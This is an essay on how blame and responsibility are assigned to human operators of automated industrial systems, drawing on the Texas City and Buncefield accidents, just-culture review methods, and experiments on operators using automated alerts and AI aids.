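The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that span, the reading depended on the liquid's density, so it fell as the liquid warmed. The instrument was also miscalibrated. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the instrument's settings came from data sheets that probably dated from 1975. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but a backup alarm never sounded. The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated, so the false reading looked normal to him.

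The operator had evidence that something was wrong. He knew that the drain valve was shut, and the instruments showed about 20,000 barrels a day flowing in and 4,100 flowing out. The outflow reading was false, but even if it had been right, the level should have been rising by about 30 feet an hour. The startup procedure did not include comparing the two flows, and they did not appear on the same screen.

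The procedure did call for automatic control of the drain valve, with a target of 50% on the level instrument. The false reading never fell below 78% that morning, so the controller would presumably have kept the valve open. As at Three Mile Island, the automation would probably have prevented the accident if the operator had let it run, even with a faulty instrument.

He shut the valve for two reasons. He thought a colleague had told him over the phone and radio not to send the heavy product to storage, but the colleague believed he had been talking about the light product. The operators also liked to keep the level high because losing it could damage a furnace. In 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, including this one, the level had gone above the instrument's range. The high-level alarm had gone off 65 times during those startups. In six of them, operators had heated the tower at more than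 150°F an hour, about twice the rate on the day of the explosion and three times the procedure's limit.

BP published its first account of the explosion in May 2005. Ross Pillari, the president of its American refining business, called the mistakes during the startup "surprising and deeply disturbing", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion*. BP also acknowledged in the account that a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have made the accident less severe. Cordeiro and Resnick-Ault (2005) reported that BP would discipline supervisors and hourly workers. A week later, according to the socialist newspaper The Militant, BP stood by its report but said it should have explained its conclusions differently.

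In June, the CSB's lead investigator told reporters that several alarms had failed to go off (EHS Today, *CSB on Refinery Blast*, 2005). BP's final report in December still counted its staff's failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors (EHS Today, *BP*, 2005).

The CSB attributed the disaster to "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". Operators had reported the faulty level instrument before the startup, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. Another supervisor stopped technicians from finishing their alarm checks, then initialled the checks as complete. The operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had also cut budgets and training, and had not fitted an automatic device to prevent overfilling.

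BP and the CSB largely agreed on what the operators did. BP argued that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion, and this but-for claim is probably true. The CSB replied that managers had let the procedures go out of date and had tolerated departures from them for years. It focused on organisational causes because correcting them does more to prevent other accidents. That is a good reason for choosing what to fix, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributed to the explosion. The records of earlier startups matter more for deciding whether to discipline the operators, because they show that this crew mostly did what crews at the refinery usually did.

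### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all used that gauge, so none could sound. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and the vapour exploded just after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

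The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have sounded an alarm and shut off the pipeline. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulators for major hazards, explains why it did neither. The switch had a test lever that had to be horizontal for the switch to work, and a padlock was meant to hold it there. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it.

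The control-room operators at Buncefield could see the details of only one tank at a time. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. The operators had no direct information about the flow in the pipeline, which increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without their knowledge. Even at the lower rate, the tank would have taken in nearly a quarter of its capacity while its level reading stayed the same. An operator who noticed this could have stopped the pipeline from the control room only by phoning another terminal, and the red emergency "stop" button on the screen had never been connected.

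The supervisors knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Sometimes they freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. They also opposed hiring another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay, although some were working 84 hours in seven days. But one of them had asked for a backup switch, and they had brought an alarm clock into the control room to help them keep track of deliveries.

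Investigators' accounts differ on whether the supervisors had another way to detect the stuck gauge. The regulators say later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm if a level didn't change as expected. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the installed system already had a function that compared a tank's intended and actual movement, but that staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912. The two accounts may describe different functions. If the installed function would have caught the fault, the supervisors had more control than the regulators' report suggests.

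The first official account did not single out the operators. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) reported that the investigation board had traced the overflow to the gauge. The regulators later divided responsibility among several companies:

| Company | Role | Main failings |
|---|---|---|
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legally responsible for the site | Its board met twice a year and never scrutinised the site's safety report |
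| Total UK | Ran the site day to day | Gave staff too little engineering support and no adequate system for filling tanks |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Left off the padlock and never found out why the gauge kept sticking |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | Gave the lever an unnecessary position that disabled the switch, and didn't explain the padlock |

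Courts convicted all four, along with the British Pipeline Agency, whose neighbouring site had failed to contain the spill. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the total fines and costs at almost £10 million. The fines are a poor guide to how much each company contributed, because English courts take a defendant's means into account when they set a fine. Total was fined £2.6 million, including £600,000 for pollution, and Motherwell £1,000, although either a padlock or a repaired gauge would probably have prevented the overflow.

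### Operator errors in 325 French accidents

Three famous accidents can't show how often operators make mistakes because of missing information. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* covers 325 accidents up to the end of 2012 from ARIA, the ministry's accident database. All of them involved the "processing function", meaning the computers, programs and displays that handle information from the sensors, and the people who act on it. The problem was too little automation in 50 of the accidents and a failure in the processing function in the other 275.

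The review attributes 63% of those 275 accidents to monitoring errors by control-room operators. About half of these errors were failures to perceive information, and in nearly 80% of those failures, the information was unavailable. This means that in roughly 40% of the accidents classed as monitoring errors, operators could not have seen what they needed to know. The review also identifies root causes, and an accident can have several. It attributes 45% of the root causes to the design of the automated system and 46% to how the plant organised, checked and maintained it.

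The remaining monitoring errors include both choosing to disregard an alarm and missing one that the operator could hardly have picked out. In 2009 an operator at a power plant overrode the high and very high alarms on some fuel tanks, and 22 cubic metres of oil overflowed. In 2011 a refinery operator missed a genuine alarm from an overflowing tank because newly installed sensors on nearby tanks were setting off repeated false alarms.

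The 63% is not an estimate of how often operators cause accidents in automated plants, because the ministry covered sensor failures in a separate review. Sensors were involved in about three times as many accidents as the processing function. More than half of the sample also comes from the chemical industry, and the database leaves out cases where an operator noticed a fault and prevented an accident.

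Floods of alarms remain a problem. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio. According to the CSB's report, as summarised by AIHA (2024), people can respond to no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Toledo's operators had more than 3,700 in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 51 every 10 minutes on average. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the CSB found that the alarms had caused delays and errors, and that "the refinery" had failed to shut down in time, through stop-work authority or otherwise. Individual workers usually hold stop-work authority, so this wording makes the organisation responsible for a decision that particular people could have made.

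### Testing the moral crumple zone

| | Three Mile Island | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators could see | A misleading valve light, over 100 alarms and some signs of a leak | A false level reading, one active alarm, and flows in and out | A level reading that had stopped moving, probably hidden behind other windows |
| What they could have done | Left the pumps running or closed the block valve | Opened the drain valve or compared the flows | Noticed the stuck reading and phoned another terminal |
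| Who or what was blamed first | Operators, by the regulator's staff | Operators and supervisors, by their employer | The gauge, by the investigation board |
| What the final report concluded | Operators' actions were the major factor, but training, design and regulation led to them | Failings at all levels of the company caused the disaster | Management failings at the site and its contractors lay behind the equipment failures |

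Elish's claim fits the early accounts of the first two accidents better than the third. If the claim held, the Buncefield supervisors would have taken the most blame, because they had the least control of the three crews, but the official accounts put little on them. Three Mile Island isn't an independent test of the claim, because Elish used it as one of the cases to develop the idea.

"Limited control" can mean too little information or too little power to act. The operators at Three Mile Island and Texas City lacked good information but had plenty of power to act, and they overrode automation that would probably have prevented the accidents. Their choices had serious consequences, although other crews had made similar choices without disaster. The operators could therefore have contributed a great deal to the outcome and still deserve little blame.

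Buncefield may differ because people first blame whoever visibly did something. Someone turned down the pumps at Three Mile Island and someone shut a valve at Texas City, whereas the Buncefield supervisors mainly failed to notice a reading. Alternatively, the first account may depend on who writes it. BP and the NRC could both expect criticism when BP and the NRC's staff wrote theirs, while an independent board investigated Buncefield. Three accidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

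None of the final reports protected the organisation at the operators' expense, as a moral crumple zone would. But a final report can arrive too late to help the people who were blamed first. At Texas City, BP announced disciplinary action 22 months before the CSB published its findings.

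## Correcting responsibility judgements in incident reviews

Official reports usually arrive long after a company has decided what to do about its operator. The company's own review takes place within days or weeks, when everyone knows how much was lost in the incident but hardly anyone knows how often the alarm is wrong. Managers can improve these reviews by giving reviewers the alarm's accuracy record and not telling them about the loss until they have judged the operator's decision.

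### Showing people how well the system performs

Douer and Meyer suggest that organisations periodically show operators and managers how well the person and the system perform, together with the operator's share of responsibility. In their experiments, students' sense of their own responsibility depended mainly on their opinion of the aid, so correcting a wrong opinion should also correct their judgement of responsibility.

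They say such feedback "may" help but did not test it. Nobody seems to have tested it with plant staff either. The paired experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because actors saw the result of every decision and still overruled the good aid too often. A summary might work better than showing results one at a time.

The choice of figures also affects how managers judge operators. Douer and Meyer suggest using sensitivity and specificity, the proportions of faulty and normal cases that a system classifies correctly. The good aid in their experiments scored about 87% on both. With 40% of items defective, its red light was right 82% of the time. If only one item in 1,000 were defective, its red light would be right less than 1% of the time. Managers who saw only the two 87% figures could badly misjudge an operator who ignored the light. A plain count of true alerts, such as "3,999 of the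 last 4,000 alerts were true", avoids this problem.

The closest test of the idea comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
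|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | one-third |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate was the proportion of the AI's "nothing found" results that were wrong. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks knowing it made people more lenient because they otherwise tend to imagine that AI gets everything right. A dairy manager would instead learn that the alert is almost never wrong. That ought to make obeying it look sensible, but the radiology experiment didn't test this. Knowing how reliable the alert is might also make the manager harsher towards the next operator who stops production to check.

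The result also supports a common objection to such feedback, that a number can make a judgement seem more authoritative than it is. Seeing a single figure shifted the verdicts by about 17 percentage points, and a wrong figure might have shifted them just as far. It is good practice for a company to address this by reporting a range instead of one number and stating where each input came from, but the experiment gives no evidence that a range would make people more careful.

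### Reconstructing the decision

A workable review could follow these steps, with different people preparing the file and judging the decision:

1. Save the alarm log and the process records.
2. Reconstruct what the operator could see and knew at the time.
3. Estimate how often such alerts are true.
4. List every action open to the operator, with its cost.
5. Calculate the operator's share and vary the uncertain inputs.
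6. Give the file to someone who doesn't know about the loss, and have that person judge the decision in writing.
7. Reveal the loss.

The evidence bears on individual steps and not on the whole sequence.

Early facts about a person can mislead reviewers. Cromie, in *Just Culture's shifting “line in the sand”*, a set of slides from Trinity College Dublin, gives the example of the 2013 train crash at Santiago de Compostela in Spain. The driver had been travelling at twice the speed limit while on his phone, and had reportedly boasted about his speeds. Within four days he faced 79 counts of homicide. But the speeds he reportedly boasted of were normal on high-speed sections of the line, and the call was from another railway employee. It lasted 1 minute 42 seconds, long enough for the train to cover more than 5.5 kilometres.

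At the dairy, the records might count against the operator. In the 10,000-shekel story, the shift supervisor had filled the container about half an hour before the alert, and a container normally lasts about four hours. According to Douer and colleagues, the control-room display includes readings from milk flow sensors. If the system stores these readings, a reviewer could check whether enough milk had left the container to empty it. The reviewer would then need to find out whether the operator could have seen this at the time. At Buncefield, for example, the stuck reading was on a screen, but probably behind other windows.

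Estimating how often alerts are true is harder when false ones are rare. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that rare malfunctions leave too few past cases for ordinary statistics to estimate the probabilities, which their own measures also need. They propose sensitivity analysis, which works well at the dairy. Suppose the plant had kept only one month's log, showing one false alert. The true average could then plausibly be as high as 5.6 a month, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Even at that rate, an operator in doubt would expect to lose about 64 NIS by obeying and 740 NIS by inspecting, so obeying is still the better choice and the operator's calculated share of responsibility stays at zero.

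In other plants the break-even rate might fall inside the interval, and the reviewer would then have no basis for calling either choice a mistake. The log can also be biased. When the dairy's operators obey a false alert, everyone finds out, because green product comes off the line about five minutes later. Where operators silence an alarm and carry on, they may never learn whether it was true, so a count of known false alarms will be too low.

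After a loss, people tend to think of the one action that would have prevented it. A full assessment also includes what that action would have cost every time the alert was true. For example, looking at the flow readings might take ten seconds, which costs at most about 8 NIS at the dairy's figure of 50 NIS per minute of lost production. That is worthwhile for an operator in doubt, who stands to save about 11 NIS on average if the readings settle the question, but not for one who agrees with the alert and so stands to save only 0.14 NIS.

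Managers could still choose whichever measure suits them. The same button press scored 3% on the information share and 100% on pivotality, so a manager could cite the first figure to protect an operator or the second to punish one. Douer and Meyer raise a related problem in court cases, where experts using different methods can reach different conclusions and confuse the judges. The best protection is probably to set the measure and the costs in writing before any incident, and to have two departments apply them together. This has no experimental support and would not stop a determined manager, but it would make a change of measure visible.

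### Judging the decision before learning the outcome

There is better evidence for withholding the loss from reviewers. Kneer and Skoczen (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, report ten experiments with 2,043 people. Participants who learned that an act had caused harm thought the harm had been more probable than did those who read about a harmless ending, and therefore considered the person more negligent and more to blame. The effect was much weaker when the same people judged both endings, and most of them then treated the outcome as irrelevant to negligence and blame.

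When everyone at a small plant has already heard about the loss, the reviewer could judge two versions of the same file, one in which the container was full and one in which it was empty, and explain any difference between the ratings. Some people may give matching ratings only to look consistent. Kneer and Skoczen tested three methods of reducing hindsight bias, and two had a significant effect.

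Hiding the amount of the loss isn't enough if the company only reviews incidents that ended badly, because the reviewer can infer that something went wrong. The person preparing the file could mix the incident with nine ordinary alerts that the operator also obeyed. The dairy has thousands to choose from. If the reviewer can't pick out the false alert using only what the operator could see, it is hard to argue that the operator should have. If the reviewer does pick it out, that is weaker evidence that the operator should have, because finding one false alert among ten is much easier than finding one among 4,000. A reviewer who judged each alert correctly 90% of the time would usually doubt the false one, but would also doubt roughly one of the nine true ones.

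Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found that bad outcomes increase blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, but they discuss whether this is hindsight bias or a more rational revision of the judgement. If it is rational, a reviewer who isn't told the outcome is missing relevant evidence. The reconstruction addresses much of this objection, because a reviewer who already knows what the operator saw has less to learn from the outcome. A reviewer who changes their mind after learning of the loss can also say which fact changed it.

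Nobes and colleagues found that people usually assign severe punishment only when someone both acted negligently and caused harm. A company that disciplined operators without regard to outcomes would punish a careless act that did no damage as severely as one that injured someone. Many employees would probably find that unfair. The company could avoid this by first using the blind judgement to decide whether the operator did anything wrong, then considering the harm only if so.

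Warning reviewers about the bias is easier but looks much less promising. In the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, even people who said that outcomes should not count rated successful decisions higher. The experiment didn't test a warning, but knowing the right principle evidently didn't protect them. Professional training doesn't guarantee protection either. When judges and lawyers know that a company went bankrupt, they tend to judge its director's conduct more harshly and to see the bankruptcy as more foreseeable.

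Managers could also do the operator's job before they judge it. In Douer and Meyer's paired experiment, the actors distinguished more sharply between the two aids than the observers did. But the actors were rating their own work, so the experiment doesn't show that doing the job would make a manager better at judging someone else. The dairy's shift supervisor worked in the same control room and shared many of its duties, but still held the operator fully responsible for the 10,000-shekel loss. A manager who spent one twelve-hour shift there would at least learn how routine the alerts are, seeing about 72 of them with less than a 2% chance that any was false.

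### Would a colleague have done the same?

Many organisations use a series of questions instead of a calculation. The best-known is the culpability decision tree of James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason argues that safety depends on people reporting what goes wrong. This requires a "just culture", in which everyone understands where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The tree is a way to decide on which side of that line an act falls.

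A reviewer using the tree first asks whether the person intended the act and its consequences, which would suggest sabotage. The reviewer then asks about drugs or alcohol. In describing the tree, Vietnam Airlines distinguishes people who took a drug for a reasonable purpose from those who took it for recreation. Next, the reviewer asks whether the person knowingly broke a rule and, in the version Cromie reproduces, whether the rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking an unworkable rule counts as a system-induced violation.

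If none of this settles the matter, the reviewer applies the substitution test by asking whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. If so, the error was blameless, though a history of unsafe acts may lead to training or counselling. If not, the person may have been negligent, or may have been poorly trained or selected, which again points to the organisation.

Other organisations have rearranged the questions. The railway company's version is Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*. In the English health service, NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced an earlier tree based on Reason's work, and NHS England's *Being fair tool* now puts the substitution test at the start:

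| Order | Reason's tree | Network Rail | NHS England |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended harm | Deliberate harm | Substitution |
| 2 | Drugs or alcohol | Foresight | Foresight |
| 3 | Knowing breach of rules | Substitution | Deliberate harm |
| 4 | Substitution | Personal history | Health |
| 5 | History of unsafe acts | – | Mitigating circumstances |

If managers follow NHS England's order of steps, most reviews should end before anyone discusses the person's motives. Managers may use the tool only after a system-wide review has begun and has raised concerns about an individual. A member of the safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together. If colleagues with similar experience would have acted the same way, the managers return to the system review, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. The dairy's control-room operator said that obeying the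 alerts was usual practice, so the operator in the story would pass at the first question.

The personal history question, which NHS England leaves out, can be unfair in a job like this one. Even operators who follow the best policy will sometimes start a wrong wash, so anyone who stays long enough will acquire a history.

The wording of the test also matters. In the version that Cromie reproduces, the reviewer asks colleagues whether they *could possibly* have made a similar error, and almost any slip passes. NHS England asks whether they *would* have acted in the same way, so a slip that most people avoid fails. Colleagues who know about the loss may be as prone to hindsight bias as managers, so it is better to ask them before they hear of it.

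Records can sometimes answer the question better than colleagues can, as the history of earlier startups did at Texas City.

However, the test compares a person with their colleagues, who may also be wrong. The students with poor eyesight for the task typically overruled a good aid that they should nearly always have followed. Any one of them would have passed the substitution test despite making worse choices than the calculation recommends. If an operator passes the test despite choosing an action with a much higher expected loss, the sensible conclusion is that the whole group needs better information or training.

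### How far reviewers agree

The tests are useful only if different reviewers reach similar answers. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed videos of healthcare incidents to 449 health professionals, managers and representatives of the public (such as journalists and members of patients' associations) in Spain. The participants classified each act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour (skipping a safeguard without recognising the danger) or reckless behaviour.

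Respondents' answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three categories. Agreement was 67.4% for acts the researchers considered reckless, 48.3% for honest errors and 46.0% for at-risk behaviour. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether an ordinary lapse deserved criticism, which most incident reviews have to decide.

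Trained reviewers would probably do better than these figures indicate, because the researchers chose acts near the boundaries and excluded anyone who had served on a patient-safety or just-culture committee. The researchers' own classification was a consensus, not an independent standard, so an answer that differed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. Agreement was low even though they left out fatal outcomes to limit the influence of severity. Hiding a serious loss from reviewers can remove one source of error, but it won't make them agree about what counts as a reasonable precaution.

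Cromie's slides describe similar variation in an aviation maintenance company. In one scenario, a junior technician used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, at a cost of $200,000. Employees chose a penalty, from none to dismissal, and also considered further facts, such as that the correct tool meant an hour's wait and that senior colleagues often used the unapproved one. Cromie concludes that employees reasoned in line with just culture, but that their starting penalty depended on their site, region, role and experience. According to the slides, managers tended to be more lenient than operational staff, though many operators might expect the reverse.

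Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whom Cromie quotes, objects to the idea of a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He argues that the distinction depends on context and interpretation, so it matters a lot who draws the line. The variation between sites supports him. A company can reduce this variation by having two people judge each file separately and discuss their differences, but it would have to measure their agreement to know whether this worked.

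### Fairness, reporting and care

Fairer reviews could save money as well as careers. Personnel Today reported that the health service excluded more than 1,000 full-time clinical staff from work between April 2001 and July 2002, at an estimated cost of £29 million. Some were excluded despite evidence that the system had failed. The health service introduced its version of Reason's tree to reduce unnecessary suspensions, but these figures don't measure whether it did.

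Icsi's *Just and fair culture* (2026), an industrial safety guide, lists more spontaneous reporting among the benefits of such a culture. The claim is plausible, but a guide is weaker evidence than a count of reports before and after a new policy. Even that count would need a comparison site, because companies often change several things at once. An article in SHP, a safety magazine, advises against creating a just-culture process where none exists, since it could add bureaucracy. It suggests that companies with a flowchart should examine how managers use it.

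Lower blame might also make people less careful. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* sets out the argument that people who expect impunity have no reason to act prudently or report their errors. Defenders of just culture reply that it keeps penalties for recklessness, the category on which participants in Lorenzo and colleagues' study agreed most. Operators also have other reasons to take care. Douer and colleagues note that a wrong wash at the dairy damages the operator's reputation with managers and production workers. Neither reply is based on measurements of how carefully people work after blame is reduced.

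Blame can also encourage the wrong kind of care. In a follow-up to the radiology experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once and 53% faulted one who had read it twice, although both missed the same abnormality. Grayson Baird, a co-author, thinks that the fear of blame also discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. He infers this from what jurors said, not from observing radiologists at work. If he is right and the same pressures exist in plants, operators who fear blame will favour whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. Depending on the manager, that could mean obeying an alert they have good reason to doubt, or climbing a ladder to look into a container that is almost certainly empty.

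## Matching an operator's duties to the operator's influence

A fair incident review can spare an operator undeserved blame, but the operator then goes back to the same job and sensor. Managers can change the job or the equipment before an incident, so that people answer only for what they can influence. This is difficult because giving operators more influence doesn't always make a plant safer.

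### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the best-known account of the problem, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't think how to automate. In a process plant, these tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. The operator stays responsible for handling abnormal conditions but no longer gets the practice needed to do so.

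An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over, just when the process needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

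After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and someone then has to notice when those alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

Bainbridge draws on earlier studies of process control and aviation, and gives no figures for how quickly control-room skills fade. But if she is right, automation lowers the operator's calculated share of responsibility in two ways, by taking over some decisions and by eroding the skill the operator needs for the rest. In the quality-control task, the inspector's share is 47% when the inspector and the device both have a d′ of 2.3. If years of monitoring cut the inspector's d′ to 1 while the inspector's duties stayed the same, that share would fall to 12%, and the best d′ the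 two could reach together would fall from 3.0 to 2.3.

Her remedies depend on the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. A person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think, but one that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process.

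Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by practicing on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she says training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

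### Duty without authority

Training doesn't help an operator who knows what to do but isn't allowed to do it. In this responsibility–authority double bind, managers can blame the operator for the outcome if he or she stays within the limits of that authority, or for breaking the rules if he or she exceeds them. The Buncefield supervisors were in this position because they had to prevent tanks from overflowing but could stop the pipeline only by phoning another terminal.

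Giving operators more authority solves only the double bind. Operators of an opaque system need better displays instead. The dairy's operators have a different problem, which Douer and Meyer also describe. Their results depend so much on chance that their actions have little effect, however much authority they have.

### Changing the equipment or the decision

Making the operator's share as large as possible would be the wrong way to solve this. In the quality-control task, a weak inspector has a much larger calculated share with the oversensitive device than with the well-set one, but the best score the inspector can expect falls from about 70 points per 100 items to about 42.

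The dairy could instead give its operators an independent source of information, such as a display from a separate level gauge. Suppose the gauge is wrong once in 1,000 readings and the operators inspect whenever it contradicts an alert. In a month, it would contradict about four true alerts and almost certainly the false one. The needless inspections would cost about 3,000 NIS, and the dairy would save a load of milk worth 5,040 NIS. If the gauge were wrong once in 100 readings, the needless inspections would cost about 29,000 NIS, so the operators would do better to ignore it.

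Even the good gauge, which would prevent almost all the wrong washes, would barely change the operator's share. If its reading counts as the operator's own evidence, the share rises from zero to about 0.4%, assuming alerts still occur on a fifth of occasions. If the reading counts as part of the automation, the share stays at zero, because the alert and the gauge together determine what the operator does.

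Extra information can also hinder operators. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe a study of 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had both on-screen procedures and an AI system that suggested what to do. Those who tried to follow both and found that they seemed to conflict stopped using the AI. The group whose alarms weren't ranked by importance reacted more slowly and worked by trial and error. Ranking existing alarms may therefore give operators more real influence than adding another source of advice.

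If the new gauge is good enough to overrule the alert, the dairy could connect it to an interlock, which would block the same washes without relying on a busy operator to notice a contradiction. Bainbridge prefers checking the effect of an action, such as whether detergent would enter a full container, to checking the order of the operator's steps, except where the order matters. Somebody would still have to look into the roughly four containers a month that the interlock blocked by mistake. The duty to prevent a wrong wash would then rest mainly with whoever designs and tests the interlock, and Buncefield's disabled high-level switch shows why somebody must hold that duty.

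Giving an operator time and authority to stop is more valuable in some situations than in others. Suppose the dairy's operator could hold a wash for two minutes while someone checked whether the container was full. At 50 NIS a minute, the hold would cost 100 NIS. An operator with an ordinary doubt expects to lose only 11 NIS by obeying, so holding would be wasteful. The operator with three clues expects to lose 777 NIS, which makes the hold worthwhile. In a refinery, where stopping too late could kill someone, a much weaker suspicion would justify a stop.

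But an operator can also press a stop button by mistake. One of Amazu and colleagues' participants shut down the simulated plant while trying to close a window on the screen, because the buttons for both were blue. Authority to override protective equipment is riskier still. The crews at Three Mile Island and Texas City used it to override automation that would probably have prevented their accidents.

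The remaining option is to remove the approval step. The dairy could start each wash automatically and make the system's owner, such as the engineering manager, responsible for any wrong ones. There would be one wrong wash a month and no delays, the same as with an ideal operator. This arrangement would reflect more accurately who controls the wash, but it would not make the wash safer.

It would also lose the benefit of an operator who occasionally knows better. The dairy could keep some of that benefit by letting whoever fills a container block its wash for the next hour. A block would have prevented the loss in the 10,000-shekel story, where the supervisor had filled the container half an hour before. If short circuits are equally likely at any time during the roughly four hours that a container holds milk, the block would prevent about a quarter of wrong washes.

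| Change at the dairy | Operator's calculated share for ordinary alerts | Wrong washes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | One a month | The operator answers for a fault they can't detect |
| Separate gauge on the operator's screen | 0–0.4% | Almost none | About four needless inspections a month |
| Interlock using the same gauge | 0% | Almost none | About four mistaken blocks a month, and regular testing |
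| Two-minute hold, only on strong evidence | Just above 0% | Slightly fewer | Wasteful if operators use it for ordinary doubts |
| Automatic wash with no approval | 0% | One a month | Nobody can use unusual knowledge |
| Automatic wash with a one-hour block after filling | 0% once the wash is due | About three every four months | Staff have to remember to set the block |

The share therefore helps managers decide who should answer for the result, but it is a poor guide to which change to make. Managers need the expected losses to choose between changes.

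### Approval without a real choice

Some companies may keep an approval step because they want a person to be responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much having a choice affects that person's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos of ten delivery drone flights that each ran into trouble. The screen then listed six actions, of which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. The available actions always included the correct one until the last flight, when every action led to a crash.

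Afterwards, participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the other groups. They also felt they had known less and played less of a causal role. They had made better decisions, as expected when the only available action was correct. Cutting the options from six to two made no detectable difference to accuracy or felt responsibility.

A designer could exploit this by adding a second option so that people feel responsible again. Faas and colleagues object to such "pseudo-choices". In their account, an overseer is morally responsible for a crash only if they caused or contributed to it and understood enough about why it was happening and how to prevent it. Providing an option that can't improve the outcome satisfies neither condition, even if the overseer feels responsible. They suggest that the option to reject every action was a pseudo-choice in their own experiment,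 where participants chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The dairy operator's option to inspect is different, because inspecting would save the milk if the alert were false. The operator meets the causal condition but usually fails the knowledge condition, because they have no good way to tell which alert to check. Unlike a second confirmation button, which would add no information, a separate gauge would give the operator much of that knowledge.

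The experiment probably understates the value of a real choice. Its AI never removed the correct action when there was one, so freedom to choose could only lead to mistakes. Where automation sometimes excludes the correct action, operators with more options might do better. The participants were also inexperienced and faced no real consequences.

### Practising on harmless failures

Operators who have a real choice need to notice when to use it. *How to achieve human-centered automation* (Legler and Bullinger, 2025) studied this with 48 people, many of them probably students, working beside a large industrial robot. The robot brought them a car's front axle carrier. They adjusted its height by moving a hand up or down, waited for the robot to stop, and attached eight strips of tape.

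In some rounds, an experimenter secretly took control and made the arm jerk in the wrong direction for about ten seconds. Participants were told to stop and return to a marked safety zone if anything seemed abnormal. Half the participants had a feedback system, with lights that turned orange during a failure and a screen that explained what was wrong. The system was switched off for the other half.

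| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the first failure in a round | 47% | 5% |
| Ignored the second failure in a round | 42% | 3% |

"Ignoring" a failure meant starting on the tape within 8.5 seconds, while the robot was still moving. Trust stayed high in the group without feedback but fell after failures in the group with feedback, from 4.7 on a seven-point scale after the practice round to 3.7 in one of the test conditions. Legler and Bullinger had expected feedback to increase trust. They conclude that combining feedback with safe simulated failures could lower excessive trust to a more suitable level.

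The figures are better evidence for the feedback than for the simulated failures. Everyone experienced the failures, but people who got no feedback ignored the second almost as often as the first. The feedback in effect gave the other group an alarm. The fall in trust may not explain the difference in behaviour, since the analysis found a significant effect through trust in only one of the two failure conditions. Some participants may have noticed the jerking and correctly judged it harmless. The study also lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether workers would get used to staged failures and start ignoring them.

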